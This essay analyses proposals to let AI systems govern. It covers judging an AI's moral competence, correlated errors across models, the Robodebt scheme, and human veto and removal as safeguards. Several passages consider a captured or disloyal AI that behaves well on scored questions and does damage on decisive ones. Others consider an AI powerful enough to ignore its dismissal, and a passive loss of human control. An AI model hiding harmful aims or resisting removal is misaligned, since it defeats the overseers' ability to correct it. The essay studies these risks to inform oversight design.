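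In a debate between AIs, two systems argue for opposite answers and a person decides who won. The hope is that once an opponent points out a flaw in an argument, the person can recognise it, even if they could never have found it alone. This should work well when the dispute depends on something checkable, such as whether a cited study exists or whether a sum is right. It works less well when both systems miss the same flaw, since neither will point it out, and leading models tend to make the same errors. When a debate depends on how much animals matter compared with people, the judge has only their own view to rely on, so the verdict is no more reliable than that view.

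Bentham's Bulldog describes a more ambitious proposal, credits it to Carl Shulman, and thinks it is arguably the most promising. Developers would build several superintelligent AIs that reason in different ways. For instance, one might rely heavily on intuitions about particular cases, while another might prefer simple theories. The AIs would compete on questions in mathematics, science and forecasting, where answers can be scored, and people would put the moral questions, which can't be scored, to whichever did best.

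The plan's weakness is that a competition can only select for things that affect the score. Two AIs could forecast equally well even if one thinks the suffering of fish matters a great deal and the other thinks it does not matter at all. They would tie on every scored question but run the fishing industry very differently. Bentham's Bulldog accepts that moral knowledge may depend on having the right starting intuitions, which success in other areas might not provide.

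Scored questions can still remove some bad moral judges. People tend to neglect the scale of a problem because they cannot picture large numbers. An AI that made this mistake about animals or future generations would probably also make it when forecasting. So the plan could detect faulty reasoning about values better than faulty values themselves.

### The optimists' reply

Bentham's Bulldog does not think any of these methods is certain to work, but expects that people could build an AI with good philosophical judgment and recognise that they had done so. Such an AI might even arise by default. Evolution did not select for solving philosophical problems, but it produced a general ability to reason that people now apply to them. Making an AI intelligent enough for everything else might likewise give it good philosophical judgment.

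If not, he suggests a ladder of graders. Recognising good philosophy is easier than producing it, so human philosophers could grade AIs that are somewhat better at philosophy than they are. They would judge the quality of the reasoning, not whether they liked the conclusion. The best of those AIs would grade the next generation, and so on. Developers could run several ladders separately and trust the results where they agreed.

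The first step is plausible. Few philosophers could write as well as Derek Parfit, the British moral philosopher Bentham's Bulldog uses as an example, but many can see how good he is. Many of his admirers, however, think his conclusions are wrong. Recognising skill is not the same as recognising truth, and the ladder works only if the two go together. Bentham's Bulldog admits that they might not, and that an ideal Kantian might be neither better nor worse than an ideal utilitarian.

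Mistakes could also build up from one generation to the next. If each generation had a 95 per cent chance of choosing a wiser successor, the chance that ten in a row would do so would be only about 60 per cent. If several separate chains of successors reached the same result, that would be reassuring if their mistakes were independent, but they would all start with human philosophers and human writing, so they might share the same mistakes.

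Bentham's Bulldog's strongest point is that the AI does not have to be perfect. People also handle moral questions without an answer key, and nobody has measured how well they do. If an AI made fewer errors of logic than people, knew more facts and took more objections seriously, we could reasonably guess that it was also right about morality more often. That guess is a good reason to listen to its advice, but it warrants much less confidence than 299 correct answers would, and premise 4 requires people to know how good the AI is before they hand over power.

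It is hardest to tell whether an AI is right when it disagrees with nearly everyone, which is also when it would be most valuable. One reader of Forethought's newsletter asked whether an AI that discovered that human values were wrong would simply count as misaligned. A reader of Bentham's Bulldog's follow-up predicted that a superintelligence would one day announce that there are no objective moral truths, and that philosophers would refuse to believe it. If an AI called for an end to all farming of animals, a long record of accurate hurricane forecasts would not much help people decide whether it had seen something they had missed or had picked up a strange value in training.

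## What happens when every decision depends on one system

Even if a society somehow established that its AI is right 99 per cent of the time, premise 5 could still be false. The premise requires either that the AI's failures are rare or that society can recover from them, and an average does not show whether mistakes happen one at a time or all at once.

### Scattered mistakes and repeated ones

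Imagine a country that decides a million benefit claims a year. If thousands of officials decide them independently and each is right 99 per cent of the time, about 10,000 people get the wrong answer every year, and the number is almost always between 9,700 and 10,300. Now suppose that a single AI interprets the one rule that settles every claim, and that each year it has a 1 per cent chance of misreading the rule. Its long-run accuracy is also 99 per cent, but on average it gets all million claims wrong in one year out of 100 and none wrong in the rest.

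Scattered mistakes by individual officials are easier to handle than one mistake that an AI repeats across many cases. A tribunal can plan for 10,000 appeals a year, but not for a million in one year. Scattered mistakes are also easier to notice, because two neighbours in the same position will get different answers and one of them will complain. If the AI wrongly refuses both, neither has a different decision to compare the refusal with.

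When officials decide amounts of money, their mistakes partly cancel. If each of 10,000 payments is typically wrong by $100, and as likely to be too high as too low, the total will typically be wrong by about $10,000. A program that overpays everyone by $10 is ten times as accurate on each payment, but its total is wrong by $100,000. (Officials who share the same training or prejudices will lose some of this advantage.)

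Engineers call a part a single point of failure if the whole system fails when that part does. An AI decider would be a single point of failure for flood defences, courts, taxes and the army at the same time. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, proposes resilience as one of six tests for any AI that holds public authority. An arrangement passes if its failures stay limited and the rest of government can carry on without it.

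Rost also argues that the usual checks on an institution could fail together. If a central bank explains itself poorly, legislators can still question its governor and refuse to reappoint them. With an AI far more capable than its overseers, explanation, questioning and punishment would all depend on the overseers' ability to judge its work, so overseers without that ability would lose all three checks.

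### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme repeated one mistake hundreds of thousands of times, using simple arithmetic and no AI. From 2015 to 2019, the government used a program to look for people it had overpaid in welfare. The program took a person's income from tax records, divided it evenly among the fortnights in the period, and compared the result with what the person had reported. Someone who earned $26,000 in the first half of a year and nothing in the second was entitled to help while out of work. But the program would count $1,000 of income in every fortnight and flag the person as owing money, unless they could prove otherwise.

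The Royal Commission that investigated the scheme described its growth in an overview reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023). Officials had previously reviewed about 20,000 files a year, checking each one and asking employers for details where necessary. In September 2016 the scheme began sending 20,000 notices a week. By late January 2017, 99,404 people had debts based on averaged income, 76 per cent of those who had gone through the online system. The government later refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off debts of A$1.751 billion.

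In June 2026 a Federal Court judge approved $475 million in compensation in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (Beach, 2026). According to the judgment, the government had unlawfully claimed debts from about 433,000 people. The judge also referred to many documented deaths connected with the debts and said that no sum of money could make good the suffering.

The scheme survived for years partly because each correction fixed only one person's debt. Members of an appeals tribunal ruled several times that averaging could not prove a debt. The department recalculated those debts but otherwise ignored the rulings, which were not published. In an April 2017 report, the Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about the government, concluded that the system raised accurate debts. Department staff had contributed heavily to the report, and ministers then used it to answer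 critics. The government gave up averaging only after two people challenged their debts in the Federal Court.

A defender of AI rule could fairly reply that a competent AI would not make such an elementary mistake. The people in charge had little excuse for it either, because government lawyers had warned in 2014 that averaging might not be lawful. The inquiry found that officials had colluded to hide the problem. Robodebt is therefore poor evidence of how often a capable AI would err, but much better evidence of how far an error spreads once a program applies it to everyone and how long the people running the program may defend it.

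Australia also had courts outside the scheme that could stop it. Under an AI decider, the same system would demand the money and decide the appeal. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that the government publish the rules and algorithms behind automated decisions so that independent experts could examine them, and that it consider setting up a body to audit them. Experts might be unable to check the reasoning of an AI more capable than they are, even though they could quickly check Robodebt's arithmetic.

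### Four causes of failure

An AI decider could make honest errors when conditions change. A system that had learned from 50 years of mild winters might plan badly for a severe one, even though it was trying to keep everyone warm. Such errors serve nobody's interests, and the AI would presumably correct them once it saw the results.

The system could also have the wrong goals, because of how its developers trained it or what its government asked for. A system told to shorten hospital waiting lists might make it harder to join them, and a more capable system would find more ways to do so. Robodebt is a partial example, since its designers were looking for savings and the program produced debts accordingly.

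The people who build or run the AI could capture it and use it for their own purposes. Even if the AI cannot take bribes, these people might. A corruption inquiry at the agency behind Albania's AI minister makes this worry less hypothetical. In Forethought's *Paths to extreme power concentration* (November 2026), Stefan Torges warns that unconstrained control of sufficiently powerful AI could give one person or a small group a decisive advantage over everyone else.

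Finally, outsiders such as a foreign government or a criminal gang could tamper with the AI or with the information it receives. Governments already face this threat, but someone who breaks into a tax office's computers today does not gain control of the courts as well.

The cause of a bad decision matters because an AI's skill protects people only from its honest mistakes. If the AI has harmful goals, or is controlled by someone who does, greater skill makes it better at choosing damaging policies and making them look sensible.

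### A limit on how much the AI's vote can be worth

Suppose there is a probability q that the AI is working against the public, for whatever reason, and would then recommend whichever option it thought worse. Suppose also that it can identify the better option with probability p. It recommends the better option if it is loyal and correct, or if it is disloyal and mistaken, so its competence is

(1 − q)p + q(1 − p).

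If q is below one half, this rises towards 1 − q as p approaches one, and can go no higher. A judge who is right with probability 1 − q has a log-odds weight of ln((1 − q)/q). So, however capable the AI is,

weight of the AI ≤ ln((1 − q)/q).

If q is 0.02, the limit on the AI's weight is 3.89. Twenty independent people who are each right 55 per cent of the time have a combined weight of 4.01, so the group should follow them if they unanimously oppose the AI. If there were no risk of disloyalty, an AI that was right 99.99 per cent of the time would outweigh 45 such people.

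Making the AI more trustworthy raises this limit slowly, but making it cleverer cannot raise it. Halving q from 2 to 1 per cent raises the number of unanimous opponents needed from 20 to 23. It is also hard to estimate q, because a disloyal AI could behave well until an important decision came up. More people will also want to capture the AI as it gains power.

The right value of q also varies by decision. Someone who had secretly captured the AI would have little reason to risk discovery over a parking dispute, but a strong reason to interfere in a decision about election rules. An average value of q would therefore be too high for parking disputes and too low for election rules.

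This limit protects the public much less if voters make the same mistakes. In the earlier example of a huge electorate with a correlation of 0.05 between voters, the majority was right about 67 per cent of the time. If we ignore the size of the majority, such an electorate should overrule an otherwise infallible AI only if q is above about a third. Someone who had captured the AI could also use it to persuade voters, which would make their agreement even weaker evidence that they are right.

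### Failures that last and losses that are final

The formula treats a 2 per cent chance of disloyalty like an ordinary 2 per cent error rate. That is correct for one decision but badly misleading for a thousand, even though both produce an average of 20 wrong decisions. An AI that makes independent errors 2 per cent of the time will get about 20 of 1,000 decisions wrong, and almost certainly fewer than 50. An otherwise infallible AI with a 2 per cent chance of being disloyal throughout has a 2 per cent chance of getting all 1,000 wrong, and will otherwise get none wrong.

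A lasting failure does give people more chances to notice it. Suppose a loyal AI is right 99 per cent of the time, a disloyal one is always wrong, and the probability q that the AI is disloyal starts at 2 per cent. After one wrong answer to a scored question, q rises to 67 per cent, and after two in a row it is above 99 per cent. But a competent disloyal AI would answer the scored questions correctly and do its damage on the unscored ones.

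The commenter in Forethought's newsletter who warned about capture also argues that the chance of somebody capturing a ruling AI eventually approaches 100 per cent, but concedes that this is true of any institution. If the risk is 2 per cent a year, capture becomes more likely than not within 35 years. The argument fails if the yearly risk falls fast enough. If it started at 2 per cent and halved every year, the total risk would always stay below 4 per cent, though nobody has shown that security would improve so quickly.

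A government that builds a dam in the wrong place can build another, but it cannot undo a nuclear war or bring back the dead. If an AI were right 999 times in 1,000 and each of its mistakes was ruinous, it would probably have ruined the country by its 693rd decision. Its good decisions could not make up for this, because no country would be left to benefit from them. If someone captured the AI, it could also make its own rule permanent, for instance by putting that person's allies in charge of the army. People could then recover only if they had kept some power of their own.

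### Whether different AI models make the same mistakes

Replacing the single AI with a council of several could reduce mistakes if the models erred independently. Three such models, each right 90 per cent of the time, would reach the right majority decision 97 per cent of the time. But developers build their models in similar ways from much of the same text, so the models may tend to make the same mistakes.

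Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one public leaderboard, with 71 models and 14,042 multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time on average. Random guessing among the wrong answers would have produced 33 per cent. On another leaderboard, with 349 models, the rate was 42 per cent, compared with 13 per cent for random guessing. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87 per cent of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them.

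Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market in which each of 20 firms used a randomly chosen model to rank applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About 20 per cent of applicants got no interviews, compared with about 0.3 per cent if the firms' rankings had been unrelated. Some of them may have been unsuitable, but the result suggests that turning to another AI may do little to help a person whom the first has misjudged.

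For a council that chooses between two options, the more important question is how often the models are wrong at the same time, since two wrong answers are then always identical. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured this for nine models from seven developers. They had to say whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and the right answer was whatever most of 100 people had said. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. The number of independent votes that k correlated judges are worth is

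k / (1 + (k − 1) × average correlation),

which for these nine models is about 2.2. Adding more models like them could never raise it above 2.6.

All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 questions. If their errors had been independent, there would have been fewer than one such case. When they all agreed, they were wrong 9 per cent of the time. Choosing only the best model from each developer reduced the number of effective votes to 1.9, because the best models tended to fail on the same hard questions. Asking the models to reason step by step before answering also reduced it to 1.9.

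Kohli estimates that panels of people were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 votes on this task and two similar ones. That comparison favors people, because their majority answer always counted as correct. But the models were worth only 2.0 votes on a separate test where correct answers were not defined this way.

Other research found even less independence. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked older models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to forecast 568 events whose outcomes were known. The correlation between their errors was 0.77, which makes the three models worth about 1.2 independent forecasters. Spiro gives 0.1 to 0.3 as typical for human forecasters. Some correlation is unavoidable, because an event that surprises everyone pushes all the errors in the same direction. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested small models on estimating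 quantities and found a correlation of 0.59 between different models, so 30 estimates were worth about 1.65 independent ones. Removing questions with suspect answer keys, which can make models look more alike than they are, changed the models' shared error by only about 5 per cent.

A council with so few independent votes can easily do worse than its best member. The table compares majority votes with the best single model on Kohli's four tasks and on a test of Colombian law.

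| Task | Models voting | Majority vote | Best single model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 9 | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| The same task with different sentences | 9 | 77.7% | 84.2% |
| Which of two explanations is more plausible | 9 | 88.7% | 91.2% |
| Which of two AI answers is better | 9 | 92.7% | 95.5% |
| Colombian law | 15 | 84.3% | 90.5% |

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports the legal test of a council of 15 models. On 98.4 per cent of the questions, at least one model was right. But models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time, and that option often won the vote. A society could do better by following the best model, provided it had enough scored questions to identify it, but it would then have a single AI decider again.

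For a society worried about disaster, the most important figure is how often every model fails at once. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) tested 67 models from 21 developers on 330 mathematics problems. All 67 failed on 17 of them, or 5.2 per cent. No vote could have been right on more than 94.8 per cent, because a vote can only choose an answer that some model has given. The correlations between pairs of models had predicted a rate of just over 2 per cent, less than half the actual rate, so the group was less diverse than it looked pair by pair. With only 17 such cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3 to 8 per cent. Variety did help, as Chen also found that a varied group of models beat repeated answers from one model of similar quality.

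It is hard to get more variety by choosing models carefully. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026), the most diverse groups of models gave the same wrong answer slightly less often than other groups of equal ability, but the difference was too small to distinguish from chance. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on software safety, cites an experiment in which mixing models improved reliability less than half as much as it would have if the models failed independently. It recommends measuring the correlation between models' failures again whenever a developer updates a model.

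### What separate developers, data and operators would fix

A council of AIs could protect people much better against capture than against honest error. Suppose three AIs are infallible when loyal, and each has an independent 2 per cent chance of being captured. The chance that a majority is disloyal would then be only about 0.12 per cent. The limit on the council's weight would be 6.74, compared with 3.89 for a single AI, and it would take 34 unanimous people to outweigh it instead of 20. But if there were also a 1 per cent chance that one conspiracy captured every AI on the council, adding more AIs could not bring the risk below 1 per cent.

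The voting rule determines what a traitor can do. If all three AIs have to agree before a plan goes ahead, as Adelstein suggests for the leading companies' models, a harmful plan can pass only if all three are traitors, which has a chance of eight in a million. But a single traitor can block any plan, and there is a 5.9 per cent chance that at least one of the three is disloyal. It therefore makes sense to require unanimity for starting a war, but requiring it for the response to an epidemic would be dangerous.

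If the council's models came from separate developers, one company's employees couldn't control every vote, and a flaw in one company's training wouldn't affect the whole council. This would help less with mistakes that all the models share. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* points out that developers train on overlapping public text, sometimes build on the same underlying models, and use the same tests. The commenter in Forethought's newsletter doubts that even a parliament of models would be safe from capture, because so few companies build them that a conspiracy would need only a few people.

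Separate data would help most where systems can observe different things. One system could predict floods from satellite images and another from river gauges. A broken gauge, or false information planted in one source, would then mislead only one of them. But every system has the same history to learn from, and none can have data on a disease that appeared last week.

Separate operators would protect against a corrupt agency, a break-in at one data centre or a faulty update, as long as no operator could alter the others' systems. They would also keep the government running if one system stopped working. Three agencies running copies of one model would get these benefits, although the copies would all make the same mistakes. Three different models in one ministry's data centre would make somewhat different mistakes, but one official might be able to tamper with all of them.

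None of these separations would correct a bad instruction. If the law required every system to recover as much welfare money as possible, three loyal and independent AIs might all recommend something like Robodebt. Shi and colleagues found that a model's errors overlap less with people's than with other models', so adding people to the council might help more than adding a fourth AI. But whoever wrote the council's question or counted its votes would still be a single point of failure.

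## Human veto and removal as insurance

A society that cannot rule out a failure by its AI decider can keep a human power to intervene. A veto lets people block or reverse one decision, as when a parliament rejects a proposed dam but leaves the AI in office. A power of removal lets people replace the AI, whatever they think of its latest decision.

Human veto and removal are both insurance in case premise 5 is false. Their drawback is that people will wrongly block some good decisions and dismiss some sound AI systems. A veto suits isolated mistakes, but people who can only veto must catch each of a captured AI's harmful plans for as long as it stays in office. Removal ends a lasting failure but cannot correct the one decision in a hundred that a sound AI gets wrong.

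### When a veto makes decisions more accurate

A veto, like a vote, raises accuracy only if it corrects more mistakes than it causes. Suppose an AI that chooses between two options is right with probability p. If people block a fraction b of its wrong decisions and a fraction a of its right ones, and the other option then takes effect, the condition is

(1 − p)b > pa, which means b/a > p/(1 − p).

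People must therefore block wrong decisions at more than p/(1 − p) times the rate at which they block right ones. The table assumes that people block half of the AI's wrong decisions and 2 per cent of its right ones, a ratio of 25.

| AI's accuracy without a veto | Ratio needed | Effect of these people's veto |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 9 | +3.2 points |
| 96% | 24 | +0.1 points |
| 99% | 99 | −1.5 points |
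| 99.9% | 999 | −1.9 points |

When people of a given skill level routinely veto an AI's decisions, they improve the weakest AI's decisions but worsen the best one's, so the veto does more harm as the AI improves.

The ratio needed changes when the two possible mistakes are not equally bad. If wrongly going ahead does harm L and wrongly blocking does harm C, people must block wrong recommendations more than p/(1 − p) × C/L times as readily as right ones for a veto to be worth having. In the earlier nuclear example, a wrong launch is a thousand times worse than wrongly holding back. If 99 per cent of the AI's recommendations to launch are right, the ratio needed is only 0.099, so a veto would be worth having even if people were nearly ten times as likely to block a justified launch as a mistaken one. The ratio is much higher for an order to evacuate a town if wrongly blocking it would do ten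 times as much harm as an unnecessary evacuation. With the same 99 per cent accuracy, people would have to block wrong orders 990 times as readily as right ones.

Adelstein's chess amateur can veto every move, which is about the worst kind of veto. A veto over a short list of irreversible actions, such as starting a war, is much easier to defend. Drawing up that list is hard, though, because a government can reach an irreversible result through a series of small steps. An AI that moved troops, cancelled leave and closed an embassy might make a war almost unavoidable before anyone could veto it.

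### How well people review an AI's decisions

Many governments already rely on human review of automated decisions. Green (2021) examined 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms, and concluded that people mostly cannot do what the policies ask. When people override an algorithm, they usually make the decision worse. In one exception, staff at a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, were more likely to override a risk score when a technical fault had made it wrong. Green also argued that a nominal human reviewer lets agencies and vendors escape responsibility for harm. He wanted agencies to show that their form of oversight works, and to win democratic approval, before they use an algorithm.

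Most of Green's evidence concerned simple scoring tools. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, came close to testing the veto condition directly on an old language model. They gave 192 people four two-option questions each, on contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. People first answered alone and were right 55 per cent of the time. They then questioned an OpenAI model, knowing that it was usually but not always right, and gave a final answer. The model was right on exactly three of each person's four questions, so to do better than the model, people had to reject its wrong answers more than three times as readily as its right ones.

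They fell short of that, with final answers that were right 71 per cent of the time, compared with 75 per cent for the model alone. The results imply that they rejected about 38 per cent of the model's wrong answers and 18 per cent of its right ones, a ratio of about two. The 38 per cent overstates how well people caught errors themselves, because in 20 of the 72 cases where they corrected the model's original answer, the model had already backed the right answer during the conversation. In 40 others, people acted as good reviewers, drawing out contradictions or piecing together the answer from several replies.

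Recchia and colleagues also tried showing people the model's arguments for both answers before the conversation began. This helped when the model was wrong but gave no significant advantage overall. The chance of a £6 bonus made no detectable difference either. After reanalysing an earlier experiment with more encouraging results, they concluded that people had probably helped because they had knowledge the model lacked. They expect that advantage to shrink as models improve.

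An AI's good record can make reviewers less likely to catch its mistakes. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on doctors' reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from about 80 to 20 per cent among inexperienced radiologists and from 82 to 46 per cent among very experienced ones. The AI was simulated, so the experiment measured how people respond to supposed AI advice rather than how they use a real product. But the effect appeared after only ten correct suggestions, and an AI decider might make thousands of good decisions before it failed.

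Judges often have the opposite fault, overriding the algorithm too readily. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in the courts, reports that several research teams have found that people frequently override algorithmic recommendations. In sentencing, Stevenson and Doleac found that a defendant's race, age, job and marital status all predicted when judges would depart from the advice, and black defendants got longer sentences, so prejudice may explain some of the overrides. The review also reports that some judges did better than the algorithm. Additional information made their decisions easier to predict and the weaker judges' decisions harder to predict, which suggests that the better judges were using relevant facts that the algorithm lacked. A society could give its veto only to people with a good record of overrides, but it could identify them only on questions where decisions can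 be scored.

Reviewers' habits also change. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) reports Stevenson's finding that judges in Kentucky adjusted to a risk tool's recommendations and then drifted back. It also says that reviewers must know they may override the system, have trained on cases where it was wrong, and be able to override it without damaging their careers. When they decide, they also need to see how confident the system is and where its limits lie. These details probably matter a great deal because, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), overreliance on automated advice varies with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for their decisions.

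Explanations from the AI are not a fully reliable remedy. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) cites an experiment by Bansal and colleagues in which an AI's explanations made people more likely to accept its advice whether it was right or wrong. It also points out that a test of reviewers must measure how often they approve correct work as well as how often they catch errors. If an AI is right 99 per cent of the time, even a reviewer who catches every error must block fewer than one in 99 right decisions to improve on the AI's accuracy. To establish this with 95 per cent confidence, examiners would have to watch the reviewer approve about 300 right decisions without blocking any.

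Most of this evidence comes from laboratories. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) finds that most research on oversight is either controlled experiments on artificial checking tasks or conceptual argument. A parliament with expert staff and months to study a proposal might do much better than someone in an experiment with seven minutes per question. It would still have to do about 50 times better than the ratio of two that Recchia and colleagues' results imply.

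### When the power to remove the AI pays

A constructed example shows why removal can be worth much more than a routine veto. An AI is right 99 per cent of the time, but at each decision it has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing, whether through error, bad goals, capture or tampering. Once it has failed, it is right only 10 per cent of the time. If nobody can remove it, the chance that it is still sound at decision n is 0.999ⁿ, which averages 0.632 over 1,000 decisions. Its average accuracy is therefore

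0.10 + 0.89 × 0.632 ≈ 0.66.

The 66 per cent is an average of very different outcomes. The AI has a 37 per cent chance of never failing, in which case accuracy is 99 per cent throughout. If it fails at some point, accuracy averages about 47 per cent.

Now let people notice each failure and install a sound replacement within 20 decisions. A failure then costs about 18 right decisions (20 × 0.89), where before it spoiled nearly everything that came after it. The society spends about 2 per cent of its decisions under a failed AI, so its average accuracy is

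0.99 − 0.89 × 0.02 ≈ 0.97.

Making the AI cleverer would help far less than being able to remove it. Even an AI that made no mistakes until it failed would average only about 67 per cent accuracy if nobody could remove it. How quickly people replace a failed AI matters more than how clever it is. If they replaced it after 100 decisions instead of 20, long-run accuracy would be about 91 per cent.

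People will sometimes dismiss a sound AI by mistake. Suppose every replacement, justified or not, causes ten extra mistakes while the new system settles in. Without counting those mistakes, the removable AI gets about 973 of 1,000 decisions right and the permanent one about 662. That difference is enough to offset one justified replacement and about 30 false alarms. If people dismissed sound AIs more often than roughly once every 33 decisions, the power to remove them would cause more mistakes than it prevented.

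That allowance is generous because the example assumes a high risk of failure. If the risk were 1 in 100,000 per decision, a permanent AI would lose only about four right answers to failure in its first 1,000 decisions. The power to remove it would then be worth having only if false alarms were rarer than about one every 2,400 decisions. Over 100,000 decisions, however, the permanent AI's accuracy would average 66 per cent again, and the power of removal would again be worth having with up to about 33 false alarms per 1,000 decisions. The power of removal therefore matters least when the AI rules briefly, which an AI that nobody can remove is unlikely to do.

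### What removal needs in order to work

The 97 per cent figure depends on people noticing the failure, having the power to act on it, and being able to govern until a new system is ready. It also depends on the replacement not having the same fault.

People could easily notice a failed AI if they soon learned the right answers. They could dismiss the AI whenever it got two scored questions in a row wrong. Under that rule, they would dismiss the failed AI in the example after 2.3 scored questions on average, and a sound one only about once in 10,000.

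Even without an answer key, people who are far too poor at judging single decisions to hold a veto might notice a lasting failure. Imagine a public that objects to 60 per cent of wrong decisions and 40 per cent of right ones. Its veto would cut the accuracy of a sound AI from 99 to 60 per cent. But it would object to about 40 per cent of a sound AI's decisions and 58 per cent of a failed one's. If it dismissed the AI after objecting to at least half of a batch of 100 decisions, it would wrongly dismiss a sound AI about 3 per cent of the time and miss a failed one about 4 per cent of the time. (This assumes that the public's errors on different decisions are independent. If one news story could turn people against everything the AI did for a month, they would need a much longer record.)

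Removing an AI based on its record offers no protection if the AI behaves well until the decision that matters, or if its first bad decision is ruinous. In those cases, protection would have to come from a human veto over a few irreversible actions.

Rost argues that a formal power to override an AI is insufficient if people lack the practical capacity to use it. An AI that ran the army, the courts and the telephone network could ignore its own dismissal. According to Rost, an AI far more capable than people would accept removal for one of three reasons. It might be willing to go, but ensuring that is the original problem of giving it good values. Its design might prevent it from resisting, but nobody has shown how to achieve this in an AI that capable. Or it might be too weak to resist, which contradicts the assumption that it is so capable. Rost leaves open the more hopeful possibility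 that such an AI might conclude on its own that it governs better if people can trust it to step down.

A fixed term would make removal easier, because the AI would leave office unless people renewed its mandate, and nobody would have to prove that it had failed. Rost's historical model is the Roman dictator, who received full authority in an emergency for at most six months. In 458 BC, Cincinnatus dealt with a military crisis in sixteen days and resigned immediately. But a Roman dictator was not far more capable than other Romans, and he lived among people who expected him to step down and could punish him if he did not. Rost also warns that emergency powers tend to expand and become normal. Legislatures that saw an AI succeed in one area might properly vote to give it authority over others.

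Someone could also use the power of removal to capture the government. A president could declare a loyal AI faulty and replace it with a compliant one. Having one body dismiss the AI and another choose its successor would make this harder, but it would also slow replacement in a real emergency.

People could keep every legal power and still lose the ability to use it. The House of Lords Library, drawing on an international report from 2025, describes a "passive" loss of control that could occur if people stopped exercising proper oversight of AI systems. This could happen without any AI resisting them. Officials who only review an AI's plans lose practice in making their own. They are also likely to hand over the hardest decisions first, and earlier officials developed their judgment by making those decisions. If the AI does well, keeping a reserve of capable human officials will look like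 a waste of money.

People who have lost practice at making decisions also have less reason to use their power to remove the AI. Suppose that after removing it, they must make the next 50 decisions themselves. If they are right 70 per cent of the time, they will make 14.5 fewer right decisions on average than a sound AI would. Leaving a failed AI in place for 100 decisions would mean 89 fewer. So people should remove the AI once they think there is more than a 16 per cent chance that it has failed (14.5/89). If they have lost practice and are right only half the time, the threshold rises to 28 per cent. Their legal power to remove the AI is the same, but sensible people would now put up with more suspicious behaviour before using it.

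*Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) describes how this might spread through a government after artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI with roughly human breadth of ability, is developed. Institutions begin to bypass human deliberation because they see it as slow and expensive. Constant emergencies use up their money and staff, and economists who could forecast a crisis leave because they can never finish their work. Elections continue, but representatives approve the budgets that AI systems recommend. In Sahoo's simulation, people's capacity to contest decisions falls past the point of recovery within 15 to 20 years, or within 25 to 35 years if they have formal ways to contest them. Those dates come from the model's assumptions rather than observations of any government, so they are not a forecast. The more useful result is that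 a right to object can delay the decline without preventing it.

Sahoo proposes requiring human deliberation on some major choices, even when the AI would decide faster and better, because people lose the ability to deliberate if they never use it. In a constructed example where people decide one question in twenty and are right 70 per cent of the time, overall accuracy falls by about 1.5 percentage points compared with leaving everything to a sound AI. That is a small loss in exchange for keeping removal possible.

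The last requirement is a sound replacement. If half of all replacements had the original's fault, a failure would last 40 decisions on average instead of 20. If nine in ten had it, the average would be 200 decisions, and long-run accuracy would fall to about 84 per cent. This is a serious risk because different companies' models share errors. An earlier version of the same AI would be a good substitute if a recent update had caused the fault, but not if the fault went back to the original training. If the fault lay in the government's instructions, people would have to change those before any replacement could help.

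### Whether a handover of power should be reversible

In *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), the philosopher Karl Popper argued that Plato's question of who should rule was the wrong one. Because Popper did not expect any method of selection to produce good rulers reliably, he proposed asking how to organise institutions so that bad or incompetent rulers cannot do too much damage. In his view, democracies differ from other governments in that people can remove them without bloodshed, for instance through an election.

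Popper's criterion shifts attention from premise 2, that the AI is the best judge, to premise 5. It could favour a mediocre but removable ruler over an excellent permanent one. That choice would be right in the constructed example, where a removable AI that was right 90 per cent of the time while sound would average about 88 per cent accuracy, compared with about 67 per cent for a permanent AI that was infallible until it failed. The result depends on the risk of failure. If that risk were one in a million per decision, a permanent AI that was right 99 per cent of the time while sound would do better over 1,000 decisions than the removable one. Popper's defenders could answer that nobody will know the risk beforehand, and that people who have overestimated a removable ruler can correct their mistake.

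Adelstein, writing as Bentham's Bulldog, accepts part of this. He says an early handoff should ideally come with a legal process, comparable to a constitutional convention, through which humans could take back control. He would also train AIs to be very cautious about fixing any values permanently, and thinks current models are already more cautious about this than most people. But he argues that irreversibility also counts against keeping humans in power, since humans have locked in harmful institutions for very long periods. He sees no obvious reason why human rule that might later pass to AIs is less risky than AI rule that might later pass back to humans.

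People who govern themselves can hand power to an AI later, and the AI would have little reason to refuse, but people who have already handed it over can get it back only if the AI cooperates or they are strong enough to take it. This gives some reason to wait while people are still learning how reliable the systems are. The reason is weaker if waiting is itself dangerous, for example because one faction might seize control and prevent any later handoff.

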